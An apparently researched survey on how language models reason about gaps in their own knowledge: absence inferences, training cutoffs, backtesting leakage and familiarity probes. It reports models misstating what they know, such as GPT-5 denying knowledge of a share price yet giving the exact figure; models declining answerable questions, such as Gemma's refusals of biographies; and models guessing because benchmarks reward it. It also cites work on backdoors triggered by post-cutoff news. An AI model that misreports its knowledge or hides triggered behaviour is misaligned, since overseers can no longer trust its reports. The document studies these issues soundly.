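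Guo and Li point out that an external index avoids the memory limit because the facts no longer have to fit into the weights. Even a Bloom filter could be enough to check for whole documents. For OLMo-2's 3.2 billion documents, it would take about 4 gigabytes at a 1% false-positive rate and 12 gigabytes at one in a million. A developer could publish the filter alongside a model, and a negative result would prove that the exact document was not among those stored.

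Like infini-gram, the filter would detect only exact matches, though a developer could standardize the text first to remove trivial differences. Neither tool can justify the closed-world assumption, because a true statement may be missing from the data when nobody wrote it down or the developer did not collect it.

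## When is failing to remember something evidence that it was absent?

People often treat a failure to remember something as evidence that it never happened. In *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, Gentner and Collins (1981) asked a man whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He was certain that he had not, because "It's not something that one would forget". He could not have been as certain that he had never shaken hands with a minor diplomat.

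The same reasoning appeared earlier in SCHOLAR, a program that taught geography. *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge* (Collins, Warnock and colleagues, 1975) distinguishes closed worlds, where the list is complete, from open worlds, where it has gaps. If a complete catalogue of Moon rocks contains no basalt, the astronauts brought none back. But if a program's incomplete list of volcanoes has none in the United States, it should answer "I don't know" when asked whether the country has any. An open world can also contain closed sets. Most American adults know that Moldavia is not a US state, even if they can't name all the states, but they may not know whether it is a country.

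For open sets, SCHOLAR used a "lack-of-knowledge inference". To judge whether Guyana produced rubber, it compared how much it had stored about Guyana's crops with how prominent rubber was in its entries for Peru and Colombia, which did produce it. It could answer "no" more confidently the more it had stored about Guyana and the more prominent rubber was in the other entries. People make the same inference and sometimes get it wrong. One person told Collins and colleagues that Venezuela was the only South American country making money from oil, when others were earning smaller amounts.

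Gentner and Collins then measured the strength of the inference. Fourteen students rated, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly), how likely it was that someone had had an experience such as seeing a robin. The average rating fell from 1.26 to −0.78 when the students learned that the person could not remember the experience. It fell by 3.36 points for memorable things, such as a robin, and by 0.71 for less memorable ones, such as a wren. A failure to remember also lowered the ratings more if the person was an expert on the subject.

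A second experiment tested how people decide whether someone knows enough for the inference to work. Students treated a failure to remember an elephant at the zoo as stronger evidence that it was absent when the person remembered two other animals than when the person remembered five. The researchers had expected the reverse, with students taking a longer list as a sign that the person knew enough. The longer lists may have made students think about how likely the experience was instead of about the person's memory. Both experiments were small and concerned invented characters, so they don't show how people judge the reliability of their own memories.

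### Noticing that nothing is there

Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey proposed in 1981 that people quickly stop searching their memory if a first search finds nothing relevant. *Knowing That You Don't Know* (Klin, Guzmán and Levine, 1997) extended this work to stories. In some conditions, readers said "don't know" faster when the story had not mentioned the matter than when it had stated that the answer was unknown. Their speed was related to how familiar the question seemed.

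*A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults* separates "don't know" from "don't remember". People took about 11 seconds on average to answer "don't know" and about 18 to answer "don't remember". "Don't know" suggests that the person never learned the fact, but even a quick answer can be wrong, because they may have forgotten the fact so thoroughly that the question seems new.

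### "I would have heard about it by now"

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg studied a version of the inference that relies on other people's reports, and named a chapter after it: *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* explains Goldberg's conditions with the example of Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States. She doesn't believe it, because she would have seen it in the news. For her to know this, the following must hold:

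- Some source reports on such matters.
- The source reliably discovers and publishes them.
- It has had enough time to do so.
- Victoria has come across no such report.
- She would have come across a report if there had been one.

Her conclusion must also be true, and not just by luck. She is justified in drawing it only if she is sensitive to whether her community's news sources work well enough to meet these conditions.

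The same paper describes Jim, a white worker in Detroit in the 1980s, who hears that the police routinely stop Black drivers for no good reason. He rejects the claim because he thinks he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press* if it were true. In the example, the claim is true, but racial injustice keeps such stories out of the news he reads. Jim's reason is the same as Victoria's, and he can't tell from the lack of reports alone that his sources are unreliable on this subject.

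### Two formal versions

In 1978, the computer scientist Raymond Reiter gave a formal definition of the closed-world assumption:

if the database does not imply p, conclude not-p,

where p is a simple statement such as "Flight 12 goes to Boston". This works for a complete timetable. With incomplete information, it can even produce a contradiction. If a database contains only "Ana was born in May or June", it implies neither month, so the rule concludes that she was born in neither.

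Robert Moore's autoepistemic logic, from the 1980s, instead makes completeness a premise about particular beliefs. Let Lp mean "I believe p". Moore's example was his reason for thinking that he had no older brother:

1. p → Lp (if I had an older brother, I would believe that I had one)
2. not Lp (I don't believe that I have one)
3. Therefore, not p.

The argument is valid, so the conclusion can be false only if a premise is false. Someone can accept the first premise for brothers and wars but reject it for handshakes with minor diplomats. To make the closed-world assumption is roughly to accept that premise for everything.

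The second premise is harder for a language model to establish than for Moore's ideal reasoner, who knows exactly what he believes. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models often failed to answer questions about facts they could supply in another context. Konolige's *Circumscriptive Ignorance* (1982) notes that inferring an agent's ignorance can be a problem even in formal systems, and considers inferences that start from a limit on the information and strategies available. A model that fails to answer one question has tried only one way of retrieving the fact, so it may still be able to supply it in another context.

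### How much a failure to recall is worth

Probabilities allow for conclusions between "absent" and "don't know". Let a be the probability, before asking, that an item was absent from the training data, and r the chance that the model recalls it if it was present. If the model never "recalls" absent items, Bayes' rule gives

P(absent | not recalled) = a / [a + (1 − a)(1 − r)].

Suppose the prior probability that an item was absent from the training data, a, is 0.5, and let r be the probability that the model would recall the item if it was present. For a famous event with r = 0.95, a failure to recall raises the probability of absence to 0.95. For an obscure web page with r = 0.05, the probability rises only to 0.51.

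The result also depends on the starting probability of absence, a. If there was already good reason to think the famous event was in the data, so that a is only 0.1, failing to remember it raises the probability that it was absent to 0.69. A reasoner that can't tell whether r is 0.95 or 0.05, and considers both equally likely, has to use the average of 0.5. If a is again 0.5, the probability of absence is then 0.67 for both the famous event and the obscure page.

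Models also claim to recognize things that were not in their data. If f is the chance of this false recognition, the formula becomes

P(absent | not recalled) = a(1 − f) / [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − r)].

| Item | r | f | P(absent), if not recalled | P(present), if recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous event | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Famous event | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Famous event | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
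| Obscure page | 0.05 | 0 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Obscure page | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Obscure page | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

For the famous event, false recognition hardly weakens the evidence from a failure to recall, but it makes apparent recall less trustworthy. For the obscure page, if the rate of false recognition (f) equals the rate of true recall (r), neither recall nor a failure to recall is evidence of whether the page was in the training data. If f is larger than r, a failure to recall is slight evidence that the page was present. This inference can't be used on a model that always produces an answer, because such a model never fails to recall anything in this sense.

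### Repeated failures

Whether asking again solves the problem of a low r depends on why the model failed the first time. Zhao (2026), in *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence*, analyses a similar problem in language learning. A learner of English never hears "She explained him the story". This may be because the form is ungrammatical, because speakers have had no occasion to express that meaning, or because they prefer "She explained the story to him".

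If the learner knows that a permitted form would occur with probability θ on each occasion, independently of the others, then

P(n absences | permitted) = (1 − θ)ⁿ.

With θ = 0.1, the chance of 100 absences in a row is about 1 in 38,000. But the learner may know only that θ is 0.1 on average and could be much lower here. For one such spread of possible values (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9), the formula becomes

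P(n absences | permitted) = 9 / (9 + n),

which is about 8% for 100 absences. From an even starting point, the learner should then be 92% confident that the form is not permitted, instead of almost certain.

Zhao also proves that a given number of absences is stronger evidence if they are spread over several independent contexts than if they all come from one. By the same reasoning, asking a language model one question a hundred times gives much weaker evidence than running a hundred independent tests, because whatever blocked recall once can block it again. Questions that approach the fact from different directions should be more informative.

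### Absent from the data, or false?

A model's failure to recall a statement can be strong evidence that the statement was absent from its training data but almost no evidence that the statement is false. Suppose a statement about a small company has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, there is a 10% chance that the training data contained it. The model recalls 95% of the true statements in its training data. Assume also that the data contains no false statements and that the model never recalls a statement that was absent from the data.

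Before the model is asked to recall the statement, the probability that it was absent from the data is 95%, since it may be false or may be true but uncollected. If the model fails to recall it, that probability rises to 99.7%. The probability that the statement is false rises only from 50% to 52.5%, because most true statements of this kind would also be missing from the data. Inferring absence requires r, f and a reasonable starting probability. Inferring falsehood also requires knowing that the data would have included the statement if it were true, and Jim's mistake in Detroit was to infer falsehood without knowing this.

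### Complete and partial records

Models could be good at this reasoning and still lack the facts about their own training data. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) tested the reasoning separately in *When Absence Is Evidence* by giving models a record to read. Every question was about something the record did not mention, and the model had to decide whether that omission justified answering "no" or whether the answer was "unknown".

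The main test has 2,500 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair ask the same question and list the same facts, but they describe the record's coverage differently. In one pair, the model is given three paper titles from an invented conference and has to say whether the conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. The correct answer is "no" if the titles come from the "master index" and "unknown" if they come from the "highlights digest".

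When the prompt did not explain the rule, three small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrongly answered "no" to 37%, 76% and 41% of the questions whose correct answer was "unknown". They got both members of a pair right 43%, 23% and 48% of the time, compared with 25% for random answers. Explaining the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the share of pairs they got right to 68%, 71% and 80%.

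Even with this help, the models rarely recognized a partial record from its type alone. They got at least 95% of pairs right when the text stated the coverage of both records, but only 6 to 15% when the only clue was a phrase such as "master index" or "highlights digest". With only such a phrase to go on, they correctly answered "no" for 92 to 99% of the complete records, but "unknown" for only 7 to 22% of the partial ones. They did better when a record was complete but its subject was too narrow for the question, such as a record of a conference's main track when the question was about all tracks.

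The pairs are somewhat artificial because saying that a master index "lists these paper titles" does not strictly rule out other titles. A cautious reader might therefore answer "unknown" to both questions, but the models mostly made the opposite error and answered "no" to both. Telling them to choose "unknown" when in doubt reduced this error but made the other more common. Qwen's rate of unjustified "no" answers fell from 27% to 13%, while its rate of unnecessary "unknown" answers rose from 13% to 31%.

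Min and colleagues found a similar pattern with titles from real conference proceedings. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models treated 89 to 100% of the complete lists as grounds for answering "no". When they saw only a selection of the titles, Qwen correctly answered "unknown" 67% of the time, Claude 28% and Gemma 3%. Larger models may do better, but these results give no reason to assume that a model will be suitably cautious with a partial record.

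### What a model can know about its own memory

A model that infers an item was absent because it can't recall it has no description of its training data to consult. It needs evidence that the data would have covered the item and that, after training on it, the model would still be able to recall it.

A model can meet these conditions for prominent events from well before its training data ended. If someone asks whether Canada declared war on the United States in 2015, the model can reason that thousands of documents would have mentioned it and that models usually learn facts repeated so often. This reasoning requires general knowledge about news and language models but no special access to the model's own weights, so another model could reach the same conclusion.

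For an obscure web page, a more accurate estimate of the model's recall probability r would help little. If r is 0.05, the model would fail to recall the page 95% of the time even if the page was in its training data, so that failure is almost no evidence that the page was absent.

Self-knowledge would be most useful for cases in between, such as a local election or a little-known scientist. Recall varies widely in these cases. BLOOM's was 25% for facts in about 10 documents and over 55% for facts in about 10,000. If we use these figures as r, with a = 0.5 and no false recognition, the probability of absence is 0.57 in the first case and at least about 0.69 in the second. But a model has no list of document counts with which to distinguish the two cases.

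A model could instead use SCHOLAR's comparison and check whether it recalls less prominent items of the same kind. If it can describe several minor earthquakes in a region, its failure to recall a major one there is stronger evidence that the training data didn't include one. A developer could also measure r directly by testing the model on facts known to be in its training data, and f by testing it on invented ones.

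Such measurements would apply only to similar facts and questions, and later training could make them outdated. For example, Agarwal's fine-tuning on altered recipes made a model less likely to mention the missing ingredients. A recall rate measured before that training would make the model's failure to mention them seem like far stronger evidence of absence than it was.

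## Do models know the date at which their training data ends?

A model that knew when its training data ended could conclude that the data contained no reports of later events. It would not need to estimate its own recall, because nobody can report an event before it happens. But "cutoff" can mean three different dates. The stated cutoff is the end date the developer publishes, the self-reported cutoff is the date the model gives when asked, and the effective cutoff is the date up to which the model's answers show knowledge of the world. For some models these dates are years apart.

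### Why training data has no sharp end

People keep writing about an event long after it happens. Suppose that 20 documents about a local election appear in the month of the vote and 5 in every later month. Training data that ends in the month of the vote would contain 20 documents about the election, while data that ends 35 months later would contain 195. Models better recall facts that appear more often in their training data, so a model will tend to know least about the last months its data covers.

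The parts of a training collection also end at different dates, and many are older than they look. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, collected monthly versions of 5,000 much-edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well open models predicted each version. They used perplexity, which is another way to express the loss:

perplexity = e^loss.

A loss of 3.45 nats per token is a perplexity of about 31.5. The researchers took the month with the lowest average perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

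The training data of one model, RedPajama, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched that data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia articles were versions from before 2023. Most of the old versions came from general collections of web pages. A collection made in 2023 still includes many pages from as far back as 2016, among them copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters missed copies that differed only in details such as spacing or citation numbers.

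Deliberate repetition can make the effective cutoff later. The Pile includes three copies of a March 2020 version of Wikipedia, and the effective cutoff of the Pythia models trained on it was March 2020. It was earlier for versions of Pythia trained without the extra copies. The method therefore finds the version of Wikipedia that dominates the data, not the latest event the model learned about, and RedPajama may well have learned about events after 2019.

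### Verb tenses and dated questions

Another test, from *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), uses verb tense. It gives models phrases such as "In 1960 there" and compares the probability of a past-tense verb ("was", "were") with that of a present or future one ("is", "are", "will"). The first year for which the present or future is more probable is, in effect, the model's current year. Across 13 models without assistant training, this year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. Adding a month to the phrase reduced the average error only to 0.75 years, and the estimate for one model was five years too late when the month was included.

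Both methods require the model's probabilities. Questions about dated events work on any model, and Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, put 1,713 of them to 35 models. The questions came from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, about seven for each week, and concerned things that were hard to predict, such as the date of an actor's death. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2. An algorithm then divided the scores into periods by minimizing, in essence,

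(sum of squared differences between each score and its period's average) + β × (number of breaks),

where a larger β leads to fewer breaks. A break after which the average is lower marks a possible end of the training data.

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. It declined to answer 29%, 47% and 95% of the questions in these periods. The second break is close to the stated cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first may mark the end of an earlier stage of training. However, at least 13 of the 35 models, from nine developers, had a break in February 2023, and so many developers are unlikely to have ended a stage of training in the same month. The questions may have become harder at that point, or there may have been less news on the web for developers to collect.

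A model may also refuse a question it could answer, because its developer trained it to decline questions about anything after a certain date. The researchers therefore tracked refusals separately from the scores, but a refusal alone can't show whether the model didn't know the answer or was trained to decline.

### What models know and what they claim to know

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, measured what models know and what they claim to know about the same facts. They were concerned about backtesting, in which researchers judge a model's forecasting ability by having it "predict" past prices or economic figures. A good result is little evidence of forecasting ability if the model already knows what happened.

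The FinDendro benchmark contains 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 economic figures, 540 share prices and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. In the first task, the model picks the correct value from a list. For inflation in June 2023, the choices were 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%, and the answer was 3.0%. In the second task, every value appears twice, once with a statement that the model knows it and once with a statement that it is guessing. One version of this task asks the model to recall the value, and the other asks it to predict the value. The third task repeats the "predict" version with an added instruction to assume that today is the last day of the month before the one in question.

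Two controls make it harder for a model to score well without knowing the facts. Inflation often barely changes from month to month, so the researchers dropped the 47% of numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78% of months, so they gave rises, cuts and unchanged months equal weight when averaging accuracy. Guessing gives about 27% accuracy on the remaining 1,340 facts.

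GPT-5 got 76% of these facts right but claimed to know only 38% of them. It was right on 95% of the facts it claimed to know and 61% of those it said it did not know. GPT-4o also claimed to know fewer facts than it got right, at 20% compared with 50%. Two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts but got only 36 to 37% right.

To find where knowledge ends, Qian and colleagues set a threshold halfway between guessing and the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020:

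threshold = 0.27 + ½ × (accuracy for 2015–2020 − 0.27).

A model with 77% accuracy for those years would have a threshold of 52%. Its effective cutoff is the last quarter for which its two-quarter average accuracy stays above the threshold. The researchers used a similar rule for claims, with a threshold of half the rate for 2015–2020. The table combines their results with those from LLMLagBench.

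| Model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Breaks in news knowledge | End of financial knowledge | End of financial claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sep 2024 | Oct 2024 | – | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | none | Jul 2024 | – | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb and Sep 2023 | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 |
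| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023 and Dec 2024 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | – | – |

GPT-5 did well on the date itself, since it stopped claiming to know facts in the same quarter that its knowledge ended. It denied knowing almost all of the 231 facts from after that quarter, and its accuracy on them was only 33%. Its denials about earlier facts were unreliable. It said it did not know 46% of those, but still got 75% of them right.

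Some of these denials may be reasonable. Choosing a share price from four options takes less knowledge than stating it, and someone who finds one price slightly more familiar could honestly say that they don't know it. The gap was largest for share prices, where GPT-5 had 59% accuracy but claimed to know only 5% of the prices. Whether the denials are reasonable doesn't matter for backtesting, because the answers still reflect knowledge of the outcome.

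Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, overstated how recent its financial knowledge was. Its accuracy on financial facts fell to chance after mid-2021, but its answers still indicated knowledge of such facts from as late as early 2023, and its stated cutoff was later still. On news questions, its last break came in September 2023. So a model's effective cutoffs for different subjects can be more than two years apart, probably because far fewer documents give an exact monthly figure than report a major news story.

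The estimates also depend on the threshold. Changing it widened the gap between the end of GPT-4o's knowledge and the end of its claims from one quarter to six quarters. The researchers gave each prompt only once, and the facts come from a single country.

### Newer models

The main models in FinDendro date from 2024 and 2025. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested newer ones by asking each model 20 times which way the stock market had moved in a given month. A model's effective cutoff was the last month for which it offered an outcome in more than 10% of attempts. Jia discarded the result if the model's answers were no better than chance.

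For GPT-5.5, the effective cutoff was June 2025, six months before the stated cutoff of December 2025. For Claude Sonnet 5 it was three months before the stated date, and for two Gemini 2.5 models it was seven or eight months before. Of the seven models with both a stated cutoff and a measurable effective cutoff, five had an earlier effective cutoff, one matched, and one was a month late. Newer models thus show the same pattern of limited knowledge about the months just before their stated cutoff. But the method depends on how readily a model answers as well as on what it knows, so a model that declined more questions about recent months would also appear to have an earlier cutoff.

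In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) treated the end of a model's knowledge as a period instead of a date. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, half in Chinese and half in English. They fit a curve to each model's monthly accuracy that starts flat at a high level, declines in a straight line, then stays flat at a low level, and reported the months in which the decline begins and ends. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the questions to see how far the end date moves. The dates and their precision varied between models.

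### Where a self-reported cutoff comes from

A model's weights contain no label with the date of the last document, so its answer about when its training data ends has to come from somewhere else. One source is the example conversations used in post-training. van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo-2 models for the current year before and after training on these conversations. Before, the models' answers to ten different prompts averaged between 2011 and 2016, and the models gave their chosen year a probability of only 4 to 6%. After, they answered 2023 every time, with a probability of 52 to 60%, and 2023 was also the most common year in the conversations. When the researchers trained a model on conversations without years, it answered 2021 with a probability of only 19%.

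Text about earlier models is another likely source of cutoff dates that are too early. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021 as its cutoff, almost three years before its stated cutoff. OpenChat 3.5 and gpt-oss-20b gave the same month. September 2021 is the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The web contains many conversations in which ChatGPT mentions that date, and a later model could learn to repeat it. Pęzik and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and training a model to be cautious could also make it give a date that is too early.

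The third source is the system prompt, the text that a developer puts before the user's message. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) examined six open models from five developers. Each model's standard software inserts a knowledge cutoff and a date given as today's into the prompt. For two Llama models, the inserted cutoff is December 2023, the same date that other Llama models give when asked. A model that only repeats a date from its prompt shows no introspection.

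The inserted dates can also change a model's answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, when asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, replied that it knew of no such meeting. When the researchers added a system prompt giving its cutoff as November 2023 instead of October, it correctly answered 15 November. The answer may have come from data collected after the stated cutoff, for instance during later training on users' preferences. It may also have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October.

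Zahran and colleagues gave models test questions unrelated to time and changed only the current date in the prompt. Moving between two dates in 2024–2026 switched a median of 6.6% of answers between right and wrong, though total scores changed little. When the researchers searched for the most harmful date in any year, they found some that lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by up to 36.5 percentage points. Much of the loss for the Llama models came from refusals, including one that cited a cutoff of December 2023 and a current year of 3846.

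### What an honest answer would include

When Jia checked in 2026, Anthropic gave two dates, one for the end of the training data and an earlier one up to which the model's knowledge is reliable. OpenAI and Google gave one date, and DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot gave none. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model's training data can't extend past its release date if its weights don't change afterwards. But the system prompt can add newer facts. Claude's, for example, reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

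An honest answer would give a range, as Anthropic's two dates do. For example, a model's knowledge might be good until about the spring of 2025 and patchy for some months after that. A model that has to estimate the range from memory should choose a later end date than its memory suggests. Documents about the last months of its data had little time to accumulate, so its knowledge becomes thin before its data ends. If the prompt gives the real cutoff, the model doesn't need to estimate.

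A model should also not treat its cutoff date as today's date. The version of GPT-4o that Pęzik and colleagues tested was released ten months after its stated cutoff, and Claude Sonnet 4 was released four months after its stated cutoff. If a model comes out eight months after its cutoff and people use it evenly over the following year, the average conversation takes place 14 months after the cutoff. If the prompt gives no date, the model's best estimate of the current date should therefore be more than a year after its cutoff. The models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested gave a current year within one year of the end of their post-training data. A model that does this may treat a recent event as impossible, or calculate someone's age from the wrong year.

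Putting the current date in the prompt can correct the year a model states without correcting the year its verb tenses imply. In experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues, a system prompt changed the stated year to the intended one in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by verb tenses as intended in only 1.7%.

### Making a model act as if its knowledge ended earlier

Researchers who backtest a model want it to ignore what happened after a chosen date. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested whether telling it to do so is enough. They asked about facts that had changed, words that had acquired new meanings, and outcomes that depended on a later event the question did not mention. The instruction worked much less well on the third kind of question, where the model had to notice for itself that its answer relied on later knowledge.

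Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve on this by having the model write two sentences before answering. The first restates its assumed cutoff, and the second recalls relevant facts from before that date, with their years. On the third kind of question, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 51% to 66%. Asking the model to think step by step lowered it to 25%, perhaps because longer reasoning brought up more facts from after the cutoff.

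The researchers also asked Llama-3.3-70B whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with an assumed cutoff between zero and nine years before each event. Their method raised the success rate from 72% to 90%. But the correct answer was "no" every time, so a prompt that made the model more inclined to say "no" would also have scored well. Questions about events from before the assumed cutoff would have shown whether the method did more than that.

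A model that denies knowing about an event may still use what it knows. In FinDendro's third task, the model has to choose a value whatever it claims to know. When GPT-5 was told to answer as of the previous month, its claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. For example, it denied knowing Intel's share price at the end of January 2021 but "predicted" the exact figure of $55.51. Llama's claims fell from 63% to zero with no change in accuracy, while DeepSeek's rose from 37% to 46%. Qian and colleagues conclude that such instructions change how a model describes its answers but not which answers it can give.

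A date in the prompt can lead a model to use knowledge of what happened after that date. Jia gave models economic data for a month and asked for market predictions. Adding only the date made all six models from the 2026 generation more pessimistic about crisis months, such as September 2008, relative to calm months. When Jia attached false dates to the data, the pessimism followed the false dates.

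Limiting a model to old documents does not remove what it learned in training about later events either. *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (Ye, 2026) had models compare companies using only filings from before a set date. When asked separately, without any documents, for the companies' later revenue, a Qwen model came within 5% in 49% of attempts and a DeepSeek model in 84%. Ye expected the models to look up more about the company whose future they recalled better, but neither did. Showing that a model has later knowledge therefore does not prove that it used that knowledge in a particular way.

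### Internal signals of past and future

A model's internal activity might separate past from future more reliably than its words do. In OLMo-2 7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction, in layers 4 to 22, that carries information from the year to the verb. When they replaced the activity along this direction with activity from another year, the model's choice of tense usually changed to match. In the early layers, this also worked with activity from four-digit numbers that were not years. The direction seems to record how a number compares with the model's current year, and it doesn't indicate whether a particular event appeared in the training data.

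In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and others (2024) found that probes on a model's activations could distinguish events before its training cutoff from later ones. They were studying hidden behaviour that a model shows only when it encounters news from after its training. Such a probe would be useful for recognizing what is too recent to be in the data, but it could also be detecting names and topics that became common later, a flaw that undermined many membership benchmarks.

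Comparing two models with different cutoffs could separate these explanations. Suppose one model's data ends in 2023 and the other's in 2025. Researchers could fit a probe to each model using events from before 2023 and after 2025, then test both probes on events from 2024. Both models would read the same text, so probes that only detect newer wording should classify the events the same way. If the probes instead detect what each model has learned, the first should classify the events as future and the second as past.

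## Can familiarity tell a model when to say it does not know?

A model can use its cutoff date to decline questions about recent events. To say "I don't know" at the right times on everything else, it needs both an internal signal that something is unfamiliar and a policy of abstaining in response. A model can have the signal without the policy, which is usually acquired in assistant training.

### A signal without a policy

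Brzezinka examined the two steps separately in twelve models from four families: Bielik, a Polish family; PLLuM, a set of existing models trained further on Polish text; Google's Gemma-4; and Alibaba's Qwen3. The questions were about 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. A probe read each model's activity at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

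In the largest model of each family, the probe separated real from invented names with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93. A classifier that used only the letters of the names reached 0.79, so spelling could explain part of this result but probably not all. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and page views was 0.28 to 0.57 in the Polish-adapted models and at most 0.11 in the others. Training on Polish text seems to explain the difference. Two PLLuM models had correlations of 0.28 and 0.36, compared with 0.10 and 0.19 in the models they were built from.

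Of the four largest models, only Gemma-4-12B ever declined to answer. It declined 44% of the time when asked about real entities and 62% of the time when asked about invented ones. The other three gave 1,600 answers each, including 400 about people and places that don't exist, and never declined. Qwen3-14B gave mostly correct answers for only 7 of the 240 real entities in this part of the study, yet the probe could use the model's activity to tell real names from invented ones with an AUC of 0.86.

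How often Gemma declined to answer also depended on the kind of question. It declined to answer 52 to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of those about cities. Brzezinka attributes the difference to caution about biographies, though Gemma may also have learned more about cities.

### Steering refusals

To test whether familiarity can control refusal, Brzezinka steered Gemma-4-12B along a single direction in layer 30:

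d = (average activity for well-known athletes) − (average activity for obscure and invented athletes).

Subtracting enough of this direction raised the refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Adding it lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model then wrote fluent biographies of the invented ones. Random directions of the same size produced no refusals and garbled the text.

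A second direction, from layer 44, gave some evidence that the decision to refuse is partly separate from familiarity. It was the difference in the model's activity between declined and answered questions about unfamiliar athletes. Subtracting it cut refusals for these athletes from 73% to 36% but had no effect on questions about well-known ones.

The experiment covered one model and 42 athletes in each of three groups, and Brzezinka tested the directions on the same athletes used to compute them. The first direction contrasts famous names with obscure and invented ones, so it may also reflect fame or spelling. Steering at every token shows that the direction can control refusals, but doesn't show that it normally does. Without steering, a related measure of familiarity predicted well which famous athletes the model would decline to discuss (AUC 0.96), but did little better than guessing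 for the unfamiliar ones.

### Checks before and after answering

A program could read the familiarity signal from outside and decline on the model's behalf. Brzezinka compared this with four checks that need a finished answer. One of them, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and computes

entropy = −Σ p × log p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. Five answers that agree give an entropy of zero, and five that all differ give 1.61.

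Brzezinka scored each check by ranking the questions from most to least trustworthy, calculating the error rate among the first one, the first two and so on, and averaging these rates, so a lower score is better. Across the four models, the average score was 0.71 for semantic entropy, 0.74 to 0.77 for the other three checks on finished answers, and 0.80 for the familiarity probe. The checks on finished answers therefore predicted errors better on average than the familiarity probe did.

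Most of this advantage comes from Gemma-4, because the language model that graded the answers usually marked refusals as correct. Without Gemma-4, the average is 0.82 for semantic entropy, 0.83 for the probe and 0.86 to 0.90 for the others. All these figures are high because the models were wrong about most of the entities. The probe also takes much less computation than semantic entropy, which needs five answers and another model to group them. Because the probe works before the model writes anything, a program could use it to decide when to look something up.

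### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because tests reward it. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score it below an answer with invented details.

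Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs k points. A model whose answer has a probability c of being right can then expect

score = c − k(1 − c),

which is above zero only if c is greater than k/(1 + k). To make a model answer only above a confidence of t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, this comes to 3 points (the paper lists 2, which seems to be a slip).

Familiarity becomes useful only when wrong answers are penalized. On a hypothetical test of 100 questions, half on familiar topics and half on unfamiliar ones, a model might get 80% of the familiar questions right and 10% of the unfamiliar ones.

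| Penalty per error | Confidence needed to answer | Score if it answers everything | Score if it answers only familiar questions | Score if it answers nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 45 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | above 50% | −10 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | above 75% | −120 | 10 | 0 |
| 9 | above 90% | −450 | −50 | 0 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, acting on the familiarity signal lowers the model's score by five points. With a penalty of 9, answering even just the familiar questions is too risky, and the model needs a finer signal to pick out those it is more than 90% sure of.

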